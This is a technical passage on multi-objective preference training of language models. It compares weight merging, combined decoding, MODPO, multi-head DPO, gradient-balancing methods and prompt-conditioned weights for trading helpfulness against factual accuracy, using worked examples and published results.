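Noise could explain both failures. The gradient from a small batch mostly reflects details specific to its pairs. If the part that is consistent across batches made up a tenth of each gradient's length and the rest were unrelated noise, two completely opposed objectives would have a cosine of only 0.1 × 0.1 × (−1) = −0.01. The team took only five to eight measurements per run, compared them with one fixed batch, and looked only at the adapters.

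DPO may also produce small overlaps regardless of the objectives. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* found that over 90% of the entries in the gradient for a preference pair are close to zero, in models from 124 million to 9 billion weights. The proposed reason is that the chosen and rejected answers share many words, whose contributions cancel. In GPT-2, the overlap between helpful and harmless training was 11 to 35 times smaller under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning, so a near-zero overlap under DPO is poor evidence that two objectives are compatible.

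*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* also compares the direction of the stage 2 update with the stage 1 adapter, and finds them at right angles too. This second diagnostic adds little because it mostly compares the update with random numbers. The stage 1 adapters all have a norm of about 49, which is what the usual random starting values would give before any training.

To check whether stage 2 is hurting the first objective, a developer should record that objective's margins on held-out pairs every few dozen steps.

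### Merging the weights

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the starting model, and $\theta_H$ and $\theta_A$ the weights after separate helpfulness and accuracy runs. With weight $w$ on helpfulness, the merged model is

$$\theta = \theta_0 + w(\theta_H - \theta_0) + (1-w)(\theta_A - \theta_0) = w\,\theta_H + (1-w)\,\theta_A$$

Here is what happens to three invented weights when $w = 0.5$:

| Starting value | Change in helpfulness run | Change in accuracy run | Merged value |
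|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.04 | +0.02 | 0.53 |
| −0.20 | +0.06 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 0.10 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

In the merged model, the first weight changes by the average of its changes in the separate runs, and the second by half of its change in the helpfulness run. The third weight keeps its starting value because the changes to it cancel.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* shows that, for small changes, the merged model's margin on a pair is approximately the weighted sum of the separate models' margins. On the Canberra pair, that gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, half the 6 that sequential training would give, because merging averages the two effects instead of adding them. Some developers therefore multiply the combined change by a scaling factor. A factor of 2 would restore the sum, but it would also move the model further from its starting point, making the approximation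 less reliable.

A good merged model is not guaranteed to exist. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best model for a weighted reward need not be any weighted average of the separately trained models' parameters. The paper also gives a simple example of averaging failing. Reversing the sign of two particular matrices in an attention layer leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because the matrices are multiplied together, but averaging the original with the reversed copy sets both matrices to zero. Two short runs from the same starting model are unlikely to differ this much, which is presumably why merging often works.

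Each update in a LoRA adapter is the product of two matrices. Averaging those matrices separately across adapters doesn't give the average of the products, so the developer should multiply each pair first and then average the results.

#### Merged models and conflicting pairs

Shen and colleagues tested merging on the same data as the pooled run that collapsed:

| Training | Helpfulness | Honesty |
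|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| Pooled DPO, full data | 0.604 | 0.306 |
| DPO soup, full data | 0.613 | 0.322 |
| Pooled DPO, 7,500 conflicting pairs | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| DPO soup, 7,500 conflicting pairs | 0.607 | 0.350 |

On the full data, Shen and colleagues found only a small advantage for merging. On the conflicting pairs, the merged model improved on both scores, while the model trained without merging fell far below its starting point. The higher honesty score on the conflicting pairs (0.350, against 0.322 on the full data) does not show that conflicting pairs are better for honesty, because the full-data experiment had three objectives, including truthfulness, and the other had two. If the team weighted the models equally, the honesty model made up a third of the full-data merge and half of the conflicting-pairs merge.

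Li and colleagues' sweep seems to show the opposite, since their merged models got worse with every increase in the conflict ratio. In both studies, each run had consistent labels for its own objective. The results probably differ because of which pairs the runs shared.

Li and colleagues trained both models on the same pairs, with opposite labels wherever the objectives disagreed. Averaging the two models equally therefore largely cancels what they learned from the conflicting pairs, which has about the same effect as filtering those pairs out. Unequal weights leave part of the effect. With a weight of 0.8 on the helpfulness model and 0.2 on the accuracy model, each conflicting pair counts at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of full strength in favour of the helpful answer.

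Shen and colleagues' description suggests that their two runs used different pairs, with the more helpful answer preferred in one set and the more honest answer in the other. The weight changes would then oppose each other only on general traits such as confidence, and what each model learned from its own pairs would remain at about half strength. The paper doesn't specify the split, so this explanation is likely but not established.

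It also makes the pooled run's collapse harder to explain. At the first step, pooling adds up the same gradients that merging averages, so both methods should start out in the same direction. The collapse must have built up during training or come from a difference in settings.

A developer can check for cancellation before running any tests by computing the cosine $c$ between the two weight changes. If the changes have equal length, their average is $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ times as long as either one. This factor is 0.71 for unrelated changes, whose cosine is 0. For a cosine of −0.8 it is 0.32, so the merged model has lost most of what the two separate models learned.

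#### Merging and hallucination

The closest test of factual accuracy comes from Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* They trained five models with DPO on different kinds of preference data, covering helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and two combinations, then compared merging them with training one model on a mixture. These are the scores on HaluEval-Wild, a hallucination test where higher is better:

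| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 53.5 | 62.2 |
| Honesty data only | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| One run on a hand-tuned mixture | 54.7 | 62.0 |
| Plain average of the five models | 57.8 | 60.6 |
| Merging with TIES | 54.3 | 58.7 |

With Llama, the plain average of the five models beat the mixture and each individual model. With Mistral, it lost all the gain from honesty training and scored below the starting model. All 13 merging methods tried on Mistral scored lower on this test than all three of the team's data mixtures.

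Yang and colleagues conclude that merging balances the objectives better than mixing. They base this on an average over helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, in which harmlessness changed the most. Their best merged Llama model gained 1.4% in helpfulness, 8.8% in honesty and 34.7% in harmlessness. Honesty is the most relevant of the three to accuracy, and the honesty result depended on the starting model.

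TIES, in the last row, is a popular method meant to reduce cancellation. It drops the smallest changes to the weights, chooses the sign with the larger total wherever the models disagree, and averages only the changes with that sign. On these two models it did worse than plain averaging. One possible reason is that when two changes have opposite signs, TIES keeps the larger one regardless of which objective it serves. *USA* (2026) also points out that such methods can only rearrange updates from separate runs, which were not trained to be merged.

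Merging can hurt one measure while helping related ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) merged DPO-trained adapters that each targeted a different test of whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Most scores improved, but the one based on paraphrasing fell. The suggested explanation is that the paraphrasing adapter's weights had moved in a different direction from the others, so merging worked more like subtraction.

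#### Which models merge well

The training method seems to matter as much as the merging formula. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, merged pairs of models trained for tasks such as mathematics, coding and instruction-following. With plain averaging, models trained by supervised fine-tuning lost 22% of their performance on average, while those trained by reinforcement learning lost 17%. With TIES, another merging method, the losses were 19% and 7%.

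To find out why, Ren and colleagues added random changes to the weights, equal in size to those that merging causes. The random changes did little harm to either kind of model, but the changes from the other task clearly harmed the fine-tuned models. The harm therefore depends on the direction of a change as well as its size.

The researchers attribute reinforcement learning's advantage partly to training on the model's own answers and partly to learning from bad answers as well as good ones. DPO always learns from both good and bad answers, but it trains on the model's own answers only if the developer builds the preference pairs from them, as FLAME did. Models trained on such pairs might therefore merge better too, although the study didn't include DPO.

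The two updates should also be similar in size. *Decouple before Integration* (2026) found standard merging methods unreliable when one update was about 30 times larger than the other. Two DPO runs won't usually differ by that much, but a run on 12,000 helpfulness pairs may well move the weights further than one on 3,000 accuracy pairs. Merging the two updates in equal proportion would then favour helpfulness.

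### Combining the models' predictions

Multi-objective decoding leaves the weights alone. At each step, both models read the prompt and the answer so far, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token $s$. The combined probability is

$$p(s) \;\propto\; \pi_H(s)^{\,w}\; \pi_A(s)^{\,1-w}$$

which is the same as taking a weighted average of the models' raw token scores. Suppose the answer so far reads "The capital of Australia is", and the models give these invented probabilities:

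| Next token | Helpfulness model | Accuracy model | Combined, w = 0.5 | Combined, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Canberra remains the more probable answer until the weight on helpfulness passes 0.81. The accuracy model assigns Canberra 18 times the probability of Sydney, while the helpfulness model assigns Sydney only twice the probability of Canberra, and multiplying probabilities gives the more confident model more influence. This is useful when the accuracy model has good reason to be confident, but it would be harmful if the helpfulness model were overconfident.

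The rule has a better theoretical basis than merging. If each model is the exact solution for its own reward and the same β, multiplying their probabilities for *whole answers* in this way gives the exact solution for the weighted reward. Choosing one token at a time only approximates this solution, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it may lower quality. For example, the helpfulness model might cause the answer to begin "Here are five relevant court cases". Both models are then used to continue a list of five, although the accuracy model alone might have produced a list of two.

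In practice the approximation works well. In Shi and colleagues' tests on models trained by reinforcement learning for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than merging at equal weights. It also generally gave the better front for summaries, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the source, and for DPO models trained on BeaverTails. Li and colleagues' results with the same kind of decoding, which SIPO builds on, also support this. Reward models supplied the scores in all of these comparisons, so the results don't show that the answers contained fewer false statements.

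Weighting models equally can make the combination worse at a task than any of them alone. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. Models of different sizes can be combined during decoding as long as they share the same set of tokens. At roughly equal weights, the combination scored 55.7 on a reasoning test, compared with 49.4 for the best single model, but it scored 22.0 on coding, lower than any of the three. Giving the coding model three quarters of the weight raised the coding score to 45.1, above the coding model's own 41.7.

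The main drawback is that both models must run for every token. Two separate models with 8 billion weights each together need about 32 GB of memory at the usual precision. If they are trained as adapters instead, they can share one copy of the base model. The adapters in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* had 84 million weights, or about 0.17 GB each, so the total would be just over 16 GB. The computation per token would still roughly double.

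### Order, reference models and replay

The order of training mattered less in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* than the losses between stages suggest. For each objective, the final share of pairs with a positive margin differed by at most 3.8 points between the two orders. Six of the eight objectives scored higher when trained last, though some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

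Training helpfulness first and accuracy last is therefore a sensible default when the model must meet a minimum standard of accuracy. Trying both orders takes four runs, but the first run in each order doubles as a single-objective baseline, which the developer needs anyway.

The second stage should normally use the stage 1 model as its reference, as in the derivation above. With the original model as the reference, the exact solution becomes $\pi_0 e^{r_2/\beta}$, which doesn't depend on the first reward. On the Canberra pair, training for helpfulness and then accuracy would end with a margin of 10 instead of 6. The developer may want that for a plain question of fact, but it also removes the reward for anything else that made the first stage's answers helpful, such as a friendly tone.

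Adapters make it easy to use the wrong reference model. Some training software computes the reference probabilities by switching the adapter off, which gives the original model's probabilities instead of the stage 1 model's. Merging the first adapter into the weights before stage 2 avoids the problem. For evaluation, the reference should be the original model throughout, so margins from different stages are comparable.

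Neither choice of reference protects behaviour on prompts that stage 2 leaves out. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some pairs from the first stage into the second. A developer with 3,000 accuracy pairs might add 600 helpfulness pairs, mostly chat, and add more if the margins on held-out helpfulness pairs fall. The developer still needs the audit, because replaying the conflicting pairs with their helpfulness labels would bring back the contradiction that separate stages avoid.

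The original model may be the best reference for replayed pairs, even if the new pairs use the stage 1 model. Suppose a helpfulness pair reached a margin of 20 in stage 1, with β = 0.1. Measured against the original model, its gradient weight is 0.12 at the start of stage 2 and rises to 0.38 if accuracy training reduces the margin to 5. The pair therefore has little effect until the model starts to lose the preference. Measured against the stage 1 model, the same pair starts with a margin of zero and a weight of 0.5, so it trains the model to be more helpful even if no helpfulness has been lost. This argument follows from the loss, but none of the studies here tested it.

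### When two deployed models are acceptable

Multi-objective decoding is easiest to justify where traffic is low and mistakes have serious consequences, as in a tool that drafts answers for pharmacists to check. It also lets a developer try ten weightings of the objectives in an afternoon without training anything, and then use the best one to generate training answers for a single model, much as SIPO does.

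Sending each request to one of the two models uses less compute than running both. This suits products where the type of request is clear in advance, such as a company that offers both a story-writing app and a medical reference service. It works less well in a general assistant. A frightened parent asking how much paracetamol a child can take needs a kind answer with the right dose, and sending the question to either a kind model or an accurate one doesn't provide that.

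## Keeping objectives apart within one run

Four designs let a developer train both objectives in a single run while limiting the interference between them. MODPO adds the second objective to the DPO loss as an offset, and Multi-Action-Head DPO gives each objective its own output layer. Gradient methods adjust the direction of each training step, and prompt conditioning specifies in the prompt how much weight each objective gets.

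### MODPO: an offset for the other objective

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, start with pairs labelled for one objective and a reward model for the other. Suppose the pairs have helpfulness labels, $r_A$ is an accuracy reward model and $w$ is the weight on helpfulness. The exact DPO solution for the weighted reward would have a margin of

$$\beta m = w\,\Delta r_H + (1-w)\,\Delta r_A$$

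where $\Delta r_H$ and $\Delta r_A$ are the chosen answer's leads over the rejected one in helpfulness and accuracy. Solving for $\Delta r_H$ and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula for the helpfulness labels gives the MODPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{w}\,m - \frac{1-w}{w}\,\Delta r_A\right)$$

With equal weights, this is the same loss Zhang and colleagues used to reduce the influence of conflicting pairs. The penalty in F-DPO has the same form but uses a fixed number instead of the reward model's score.

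#### One conflicting pair

Suppose three of four helpfulness judges choose the Sydney sentence, and the accuracy reward model scores the Canberra sentence higher by 3. Let β be 0.1 and $w$ be 0.5. At the start of training, each label for Sydney has a gradient weight of σ(−3), or 0.047, because the accuracy reward contradicts it. The one label for Canberra has a weight of 0.953, about 20 times as large, so it outweighs the three Sydney labels combined.

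The margin settles at (0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × log 3) / β = 0.95 / β = 9.5 in Canberra's favour. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, it would settle at 2.8 in Sydney's favour. The two answers tie at a weight of 0.73.

A weighted sum of two DPO losses would give a compromise that depends less on the size of the accuracy lead than MODPO's does. A lead of 3 means that 95% of accuracy labels would favour Canberra, and equal weights would then give Canberra a margin of 4.1. Doubling the lead to 6 would raise that margin only to 5.1, but it would raise the MODPO margin from 9.5 to 24.5. MODPO's greater sensitivity to the lead helps only if the reward model's confidence is justified.

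The example depends on one judge having chosen Canberra. If every helpfulness label for the pair favoured Sydney, MODPO would initially push the model towards Sydney about a fifth as hard as ordinary DPO, but it would never push the model towards Canberra. The model could move towards Canberra only by learning from similar pairs in which the more helpful answer is also factual.

#### What the experiments measured

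Zhou and colleagues' most relevant test used questions about a supplied Wikipedia passage, with overall human preference and factuality as the two objectives. They found that MODPO gave better trade-offs between the two than reinforcement learning on the same weighted reward, and that increasing the weight on factuality did little harm to the preference score. Training each model took 9.4 GPU-hours with MODPO, compared with 34.0 with reinforcement learning. However, the reward models that scored the answers had also guided the training, so the result doesn't establish that the answers contained fewer errors.

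On BeaverTails, with labels simulated by reward models, MODPO also beat DPO soups and a weighted sum of DPO losses. The researchers suggest that the weighted sum did worse partly because it learned from two noisy sets of labels at once.

MODPO has a practical advantage for accuracy because the second objective doesn't need preference pairs. In the Wikipedia test, the factuality signal came from labels for individual errors. A developer could also use scores from a claim-by-claim checker, computed before training so that no reward model has to stay in memory. The main drawback is that every new weight requires another training run.

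### Multi-Action-Head DPO: an output layer for each objective

A language model's last layer turns an internal vector into a score for every possible next token. Multi-Action-Head DPO keeps one shared network for everything before that layer and gives each objective its own copy of the layer, called a head. If $h$ is the internal vector and $W_i$ the output layer for objective $i$, the model's predictions and training loss are

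$$\pi_i(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:t}) = \text{softmax}(W_i^\top h), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(D_i;\, \theta, W_i)$$

where $D_i$ contains the pairs for objective $i$, $\theta$ is the shared network and $\alpha_i$ is the objective's weight in training. The heads start as copies of the original output layer with small random changes. Helpfulness pairs then train only the helpfulness head and the shared network, and accuracy pairs train only the accuracy head and the shared network.

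Using separate heads removes the loss floor of 0.693 on a pair with both labels, since the helpfulness head can favour Sydney while the accuracy head favours Canberra. It can also reduce conflict in the shared network. Suppose the network computes a number for how confident an answer sounds, and both heads initially use it to favour Sydney. The two labels push that number in opposite directions, and their effects cancel. But the labels also change the heads. Once the accuracy head uses the number to favour Canberra, a clearer confidence signal lowers both losses.

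When the model writes an answer, the developer can use one head or take a weighted average of the heads' token scores. The average works like multi-objective decoding, but most of the computation happens only once.

#### Scores on the full data and on conflicting pairs

Shen and colleagues compared the heads with MODPO on UltraFeedback, using the full data and then the 7,500 conflicting pairs on which pooled DPO had collapsed:

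| Training | Full data: helpfulness | Full data: honesty | Full data: truthfulness | Conflicting pairs: helpfulness | Conflicting pairs: honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.580 | 0.304 | 0.189 | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| MODPO | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.233 | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Helpfulness head | 0.631 | 0.347 | 0.224 | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Honesty head | 0.626 | 0.352 | 0.230 | 0.605 | 0.360 |
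| Truthfulness head | 0.626 | 0.346 | 0.229 | – | – |
| Average of the heads | 0.639 | 0.369 | 0.248 | 0.612 | 0.353 |

On the conflicting pairs, each head scored highest on its own objective, but the heads differed by only 0.015 in helpfulness and 0.010 in honesty. MODPO and the average of the heads were equally helpful. The average scored 0.014 higher in honesty, which is only slightly more than its standard deviation across three runs. DPO soups scored about as well as the average. In this experiment, keeping the objectives apart clearly mattered, but the choice of method made little difference.

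On the full data, the average beat every individual head on all three scores, including the one for that head's own objective. A trade-off between objectives wouldn't produce that result. Averaging several slightly different predictions often improves a model by cancelling out some of their errors, which may have happened here. Training several heads on the *same* pooled data and averaging them would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

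Like the merging results, these scores make the pooled run's collapse harder to explain. The output layer holds only about 7% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and the rest of the network initially receives nearly the same combined gradient as in a pooled run.

#### Accuracy with an answer key

Mathematics provides the most objective test of accuracy, and the other goal there was an engaging explanation. The starting model got 71.1% of the answers right, compared with 72.5% for pooled DPO, 72.8% for MODPO and 73.5% for the accuracy head. The gains are small, and the differences between the methods are within the noise. The heads' advantage was in engagement, where the average of the heads reached 87%, compared with 72% for pooled DPO.

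Adjusting the weights on the heads had little effect. Moving all the weight from the accuracy head to the engagement head lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 72.7% and raised engagement from 86.7% to 88.4%. In a third test, on tutoring conversations, the average of the heads scored 68.9% for accuracy and 45.1% for engagement, which was no better overall than the pooled run's 70.4% and 44.6%.

#### Latency and memory

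Using two heads on a 7-billion-weight model raised memory use by 7%, from 14.57 to 15.61 GB. The extra gigabyte is about the size of one output layer. Average time per answer rose by 13%, from 9.26 to 10.46 seconds, but tokens per second fell by only 0.45%. Multiplying time by speed suggests that the answers grew from about 620 tokens to 698. Most of the added time therefore seems to come from longer answers, and computing a second set of scores adds almost none.

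### Gradient methods: changing the direction of each step

Gradient methods keep one output layer. At each step, they compute the DPO gradient for each objective separately and then determine how to combine the gradients. They can help when the gradients partly conflict but some update direction still improves both objectives.

The toy reward for the two blood-pressure pairs shows how. The initial pull on its weights for detail and checked claims is an arrow pointing to (1, 0) for the helpfulness pair and to (−1, 1) for the accuracy pair. To estimate how much a step helps an objective, multiply the step by that objective's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and add the results:

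| Method, with equal weights | Step (detail, checked claims) | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| RACO | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) finds the shortest vector that a weighted average of the helpfulness and accuracy gradients can produce. In this example, it gives helpfulness a weight of 0.6 and accuracy 0.4, and the resulting step improves both equally. With MGDA, the developer can't specify which objective matters more.

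RACO, the method from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, starts with the developer's weighted sum and adds a correction. If $g_H$ and $g_A$ are the two gradients and $g_0 = w g_H + (1-w) g_A$, the update follows

$$G = g_0 + \kappa\,\lVert g_0 \rVert\, \frac{\tilde G}{\lVert \tilde G \rVert}, \qquad \tilde G = \min(p, w)\, g_H + \min(1-p,\, 1-w)\, g_A$$

The number $p$ sets the mix of gradients in the correction. The method chooses the $p$ between 0 and 1 that minimizes $G_p^\top g_0 + \kappa \lVert g_0\rVert \lVert G_p\rVert$, where $G_p = p\,g_H + (1-p)\,g_A$. This choice favours the objective that would otherwise gain least. The constant $\kappa$ limits the size of the correction and is 0.4 in the table. The two minimums cap each objective's share at the developer's own weight, so that the correction doesn't give too much weight to an objective the developer considers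 minor.

RACO can still make one objective worse. With a weight of 0.8 on accuracy, the weighted sum gives a step of (−0.6, 0.8), which lowers helpfulness by 0.6 and improves accuracy by 1.4. RACO with $\kappa = 0.4$ changes the step to (−0.2, 0.8), which lowers helpfulness by 0.2 and improves accuracy by 1.0.

#### When the gradients are exactly opposite

If the two arrows are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), every step that helps one objective harms the other. MGDA combines them into an arrow of length zero and stops. RACO has no sideways direction to correct in, so it follows the weighted sum. Chen and colleagues prove that their method can settle only where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. On a single pair with both labels, an ordinary weighted run would reach the same compromise.

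With several such pairs, spreading the compromise evenly across them can still improve both objectives slightly. Chen and colleagues give a toy example of two prompts with opposite labels, where the margins for the second objective start at 0 and 0.5. Setting both margins to 0.25 would lower the average loss from 1.41 to 1.31 for the first objective and from 0.41 to 0.31 for the second. From there, neither objective can improve without harming the other.

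The same limit applies to RACO's main experiment. The team trained two models on 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, with human judgements of quality as one objective and brevity as the other. The quality and brevity labels disagreed on 60% of the pairs. RACO gave the best trade-offs between the two objectives, and when quality had 80% of the weight, it was the only method to improve both scores on the Llama model.

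For each objective, the score on a pair was the logistic function of the chosen answer's lead in log-probability. When the labels are opposite, the two scores on a pair add up to 1 whatever the model does, so any increase in the sum of the average scores must come from the pairs where the labels agree. RACO may have been better at learning from those pairs despite the pairs with opposite labels, which is useful, but it couldn't have resolved the contradictions.

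Chen and colleagues also tested the trade-off between quality and faithfulness to the source, which is closer to factual accuracy. RACO again gave a better Pareto front, especially with unequal weights, although the scores came from two judge models. On BeaverTails, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, its win rates against other methods ranged from 43% to 79%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 166 prompts, so each has a margin of error of nearly eight points, and several cannot be distinguished from a tie. The team also had to tune $\kappa$, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 depending on the model.

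#### MGDA-Decoupled

Original MGDA has an awkward flaw: it favours whichever objective has the shortest gradient, which may be the one the model has already learned. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, correct for this by dividing each gradient by its loss before choosing the coefficients $c_i$:

$$\min_{c_i \ge 0,\ \sum c_i = 1} \left\lVert \sum_i c_i\, \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_i}{\mathcal{L}_i} \right\rVert, \qquad \text{then step along } -\sum_i c_i \nabla \mathcal{L}_i$$

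In a two-dimensional test where both objectives had the same best point, the method reached it in 265 steps. Optimizing an equal-weight sum of the objectives took 1,201 steps, and the original MGDA got stuck.

The formula doesn't guarantee a direction that improves every objective, although the paper describes the method that way. It chooses coefficients for the rescaled gradients and then applies them to the original ones. Suppose both weights in the toy reward have reached 1.1, so that the helpfulness pair has a loss of 0.288 while the accuracy pair is still at 0.693. The coefficients are 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.45 for accuracy, and the resulting step reduces the weight on detail, which increases the helpfulness loss. This may be a sensible tradeoff to let accuracy catch up.

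The experiment used UltraFeedback's four ratings, with separate pairs for each. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with the highest-rated answers in the dataset. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points:

| Training | Gemma-2-2B: helpfulness | Gemma-2-2B: truthfulness | Qwen2.5-0.5B: helpfulness | Qwen2.5-0.5B: truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 17.7 | 11.3 | −61.4 | −54.9 |
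| One label from the summed ratings | 16.9 | 11.1 | −58.8 | −51.7 |
| Equal-weight sum of four losses | 19.1 | 11.9 | −57.4 | −51.7 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 19.4 | 12.2 | −57.1 | −51.4 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat the equal-weight sum by 0.3 points in every column. Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested whether each method improved significantly on the starting model, but not whether MGDA-Decoupled was significantly better than the equal-weight sum. For Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled's gain in truthfulness over the starting model was not significant.

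They suggest that the gains were small because the models had already been tuned, the four ratings often agree, and a high β of 0.5 pulled every objective towards the same reference model. The near-perpendicular gradients measured in sequential training point to a similar explanation, because simply adding two gradients at right angles already improves both objectives. Gradient methods can help most when the gradients conflict substantially but are not exact opposites.

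### Prompt conditioning: telling the model which weights apply

Conditioning puts the missing information into the prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, call their version MO-ODPO. Each training step works as follows:

1. The software draws a random set of weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for accuracy, and writes them at the start of the prompt.
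2. The model writes two answers.
3. A reward model for each objective scores both answers without seeing the weights.
4. The software adds up the scores using the weights. The answer with the higher total becomes the chosen one.
5. The model takes an ordinary DPO step on that pair, with the weights still in the prompt.

Suppose the model writes the two answers from the earlier scalarization example, where Sydney scored 4 for helpfulness and 2 for accuracy, and Canberra scored 2 and 5:

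| Weights in the prompt | Sydney's total | Canberra's total | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 0.8, accuracy 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 | Sydney |
| Helpfulness 0.2, accuracy 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.4 | Canberra |

These labels would contradict each other if the prompt didn't include the weights. Adding the weights makes the two rows different prompts, so DPO can fit a separate margin to each, and the loss on both can approach zero. The reward for accuracy stays the same, but the weights now indicate which label applies.

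A developer who already has conflicting preference pairs could try a simpler version that uses each pair twice, once with "judge by helpfulness" in the prompt and the helpfulness label, and once with "judge by accuracy" and the accuracy label. This needs no reward models, but it trains the model only at the two extremes, so asking it to balance the two might not work.

#### Results, and sensitivity to the training weights

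Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on summaries scored for quality and factual consistency with the source. Across eleven weightings of the objectives, it gave better trade-offs than two other prompt-based methods and than merging models trained by reinforcement learning. Merging models trained with online DPO reached higher scores on each single objective but gave worse trade-offs between those extremes.

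Some of the gain in factuality may come from shorter summaries, because the reward model for consistency scored those higher. A separate judge, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, also favoured MO-ODPO, but it assessed the summaries for quality and conciseness, not for factual errors.

The model can also fail to learn what the weights mean. Gupta and colleagues found that when training drew mostly extreme weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, the model could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. When training for summarization drew mostly balanced weights, the model wrote much the same kind of summary whatever weights the prompt specified. The best settings differed between the two tasks, so a developer working on accuracy would have to search for the right settings themselves.

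Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, found a similar problem in reinforcement learning. Balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness, but extreme weights worked better for humour and helpfulness. During training, their method, MAESTRO, shifts its sampling towards the weights at which the model currently scores worst. It gave the best Pareto front on most tasks and took 8.95 GPU-hours, less than half as many as any alternative. It uses reinforcement learning throughout, so the results don't show how well the idea would work with DPO.

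#### Who sets the weights?

During training, the software sets the weights on helpfulness and accuracy at random. Once the model is in use, the user, the company that builds a product on the model, or the developer (through a default) has to choose them. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) instead infers suitable weights from each prompt. This could suit an assistant that both writes bedtime stories and answers questions about drug doses, but a wrong guess on a medical question would lower the weight on accuracy without anyone noticing.

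Giving users full control makes sense for qualities like length or humour, but is much harder to defend for factual accuracy, because few people who ask for a more helpful answer would be willing to accept a false one. In the example above, any accuracy weight over 0.4 favours Canberra, so a developer could sample only accuracy weights of 0.5 or more in training and refuse lower settings in the product. The right minimum depends on the reward models' scales, so the developer would have to check it on real conflicting pairs.

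The weights don't guarantee accurate answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the weights influence the model's answers but don't strictly control them. The weights are also ordinary text, so a user or a pasted document could include a line that looks like a new weight setting. The product should insert the real weights itself, and the developer should test whether the model follows fake ones.

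### When nobody recorded which objective a label reflects

All these designs require the developer to know what each label measures. Mix-DPO is a variant for data without that information, such as thumbs-up clicks, and it infers which of several objectives each label reflects.

The standard way to make such an inference is to train a mixture of models and divide each label between them according to how well each one predicts it. Suppose two models start with equal prior probability. For a label that chooses Sydney, one model gives that choice a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.1. The chance that the label belongs to the first model's objective is

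$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.89$$

The label then counts for 89% in training the first model and 11% in training the second. After many rounds, the two models should specialize in different kinds of preference.

Those kinds need not be helpfulness and accuracy, though. If the clearest division in the data is between people who like long answers and people who like short ones, the mixture will probably learn that division instead. Testing both models on a few hundred pairs with known accuracy labels would show whether either had learned to favor factual answers.

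### What each design needs

| Design | Labels or scores | Extra memory | To change the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | Pairs for one objective and scores for the other | None in training if the scores are computed first | Train again |
| Multi-Action-Head DPO | Pairs for each objective | One output layer per objective, in training and use | Change the weights on the heads |
| RACO | Pairs for each objective | One gradient per objective, in training only | Train again |
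| MGDA-Decoupled | Pairs for each objective | One gradient per objective, in training only | No setting for this |
| MO-ODPO | Prompts and a reward model for each objective | The reward models, in training only | Change the prompt |

Each stored gradient for an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 GB of memory at two bytes per weight, although training only small adapters would reduce that to a fraction of a gigabyte. MO-ODPO avoids this memory use but has to generate and score two new answers for every training example, which ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't have to do.

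Being able to change the balance after training also requires more testing. For a model trained with MODPO or RACO, the developer has to check only one balance against the minimum standard for accuracy. With separate heads or weights in the prompt, the developer has to check every setting the product allows, including what happens when a request gives no weights.

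## Using reward models that score several dimensions

A multi-dimensional reward model gives each answer a separate score for each quality, such as helpfulness and correctness. Developers can use the scores to label preference pairs for DPO, to reward a model directly in reinforcement learning, or to choose between candidate answers while a model is writing. Each use needs a rule for turning the scores into one decision, and a poor rule can undo the benefit of separate scores.

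### How ArmoRM scores an answer

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, ArmoRM, built from Llama-3 8B. It learns from ratings instead of pair labels, which would not distinguish a pair of responses rated 5 and 1 from a pair rated 3 and 2.

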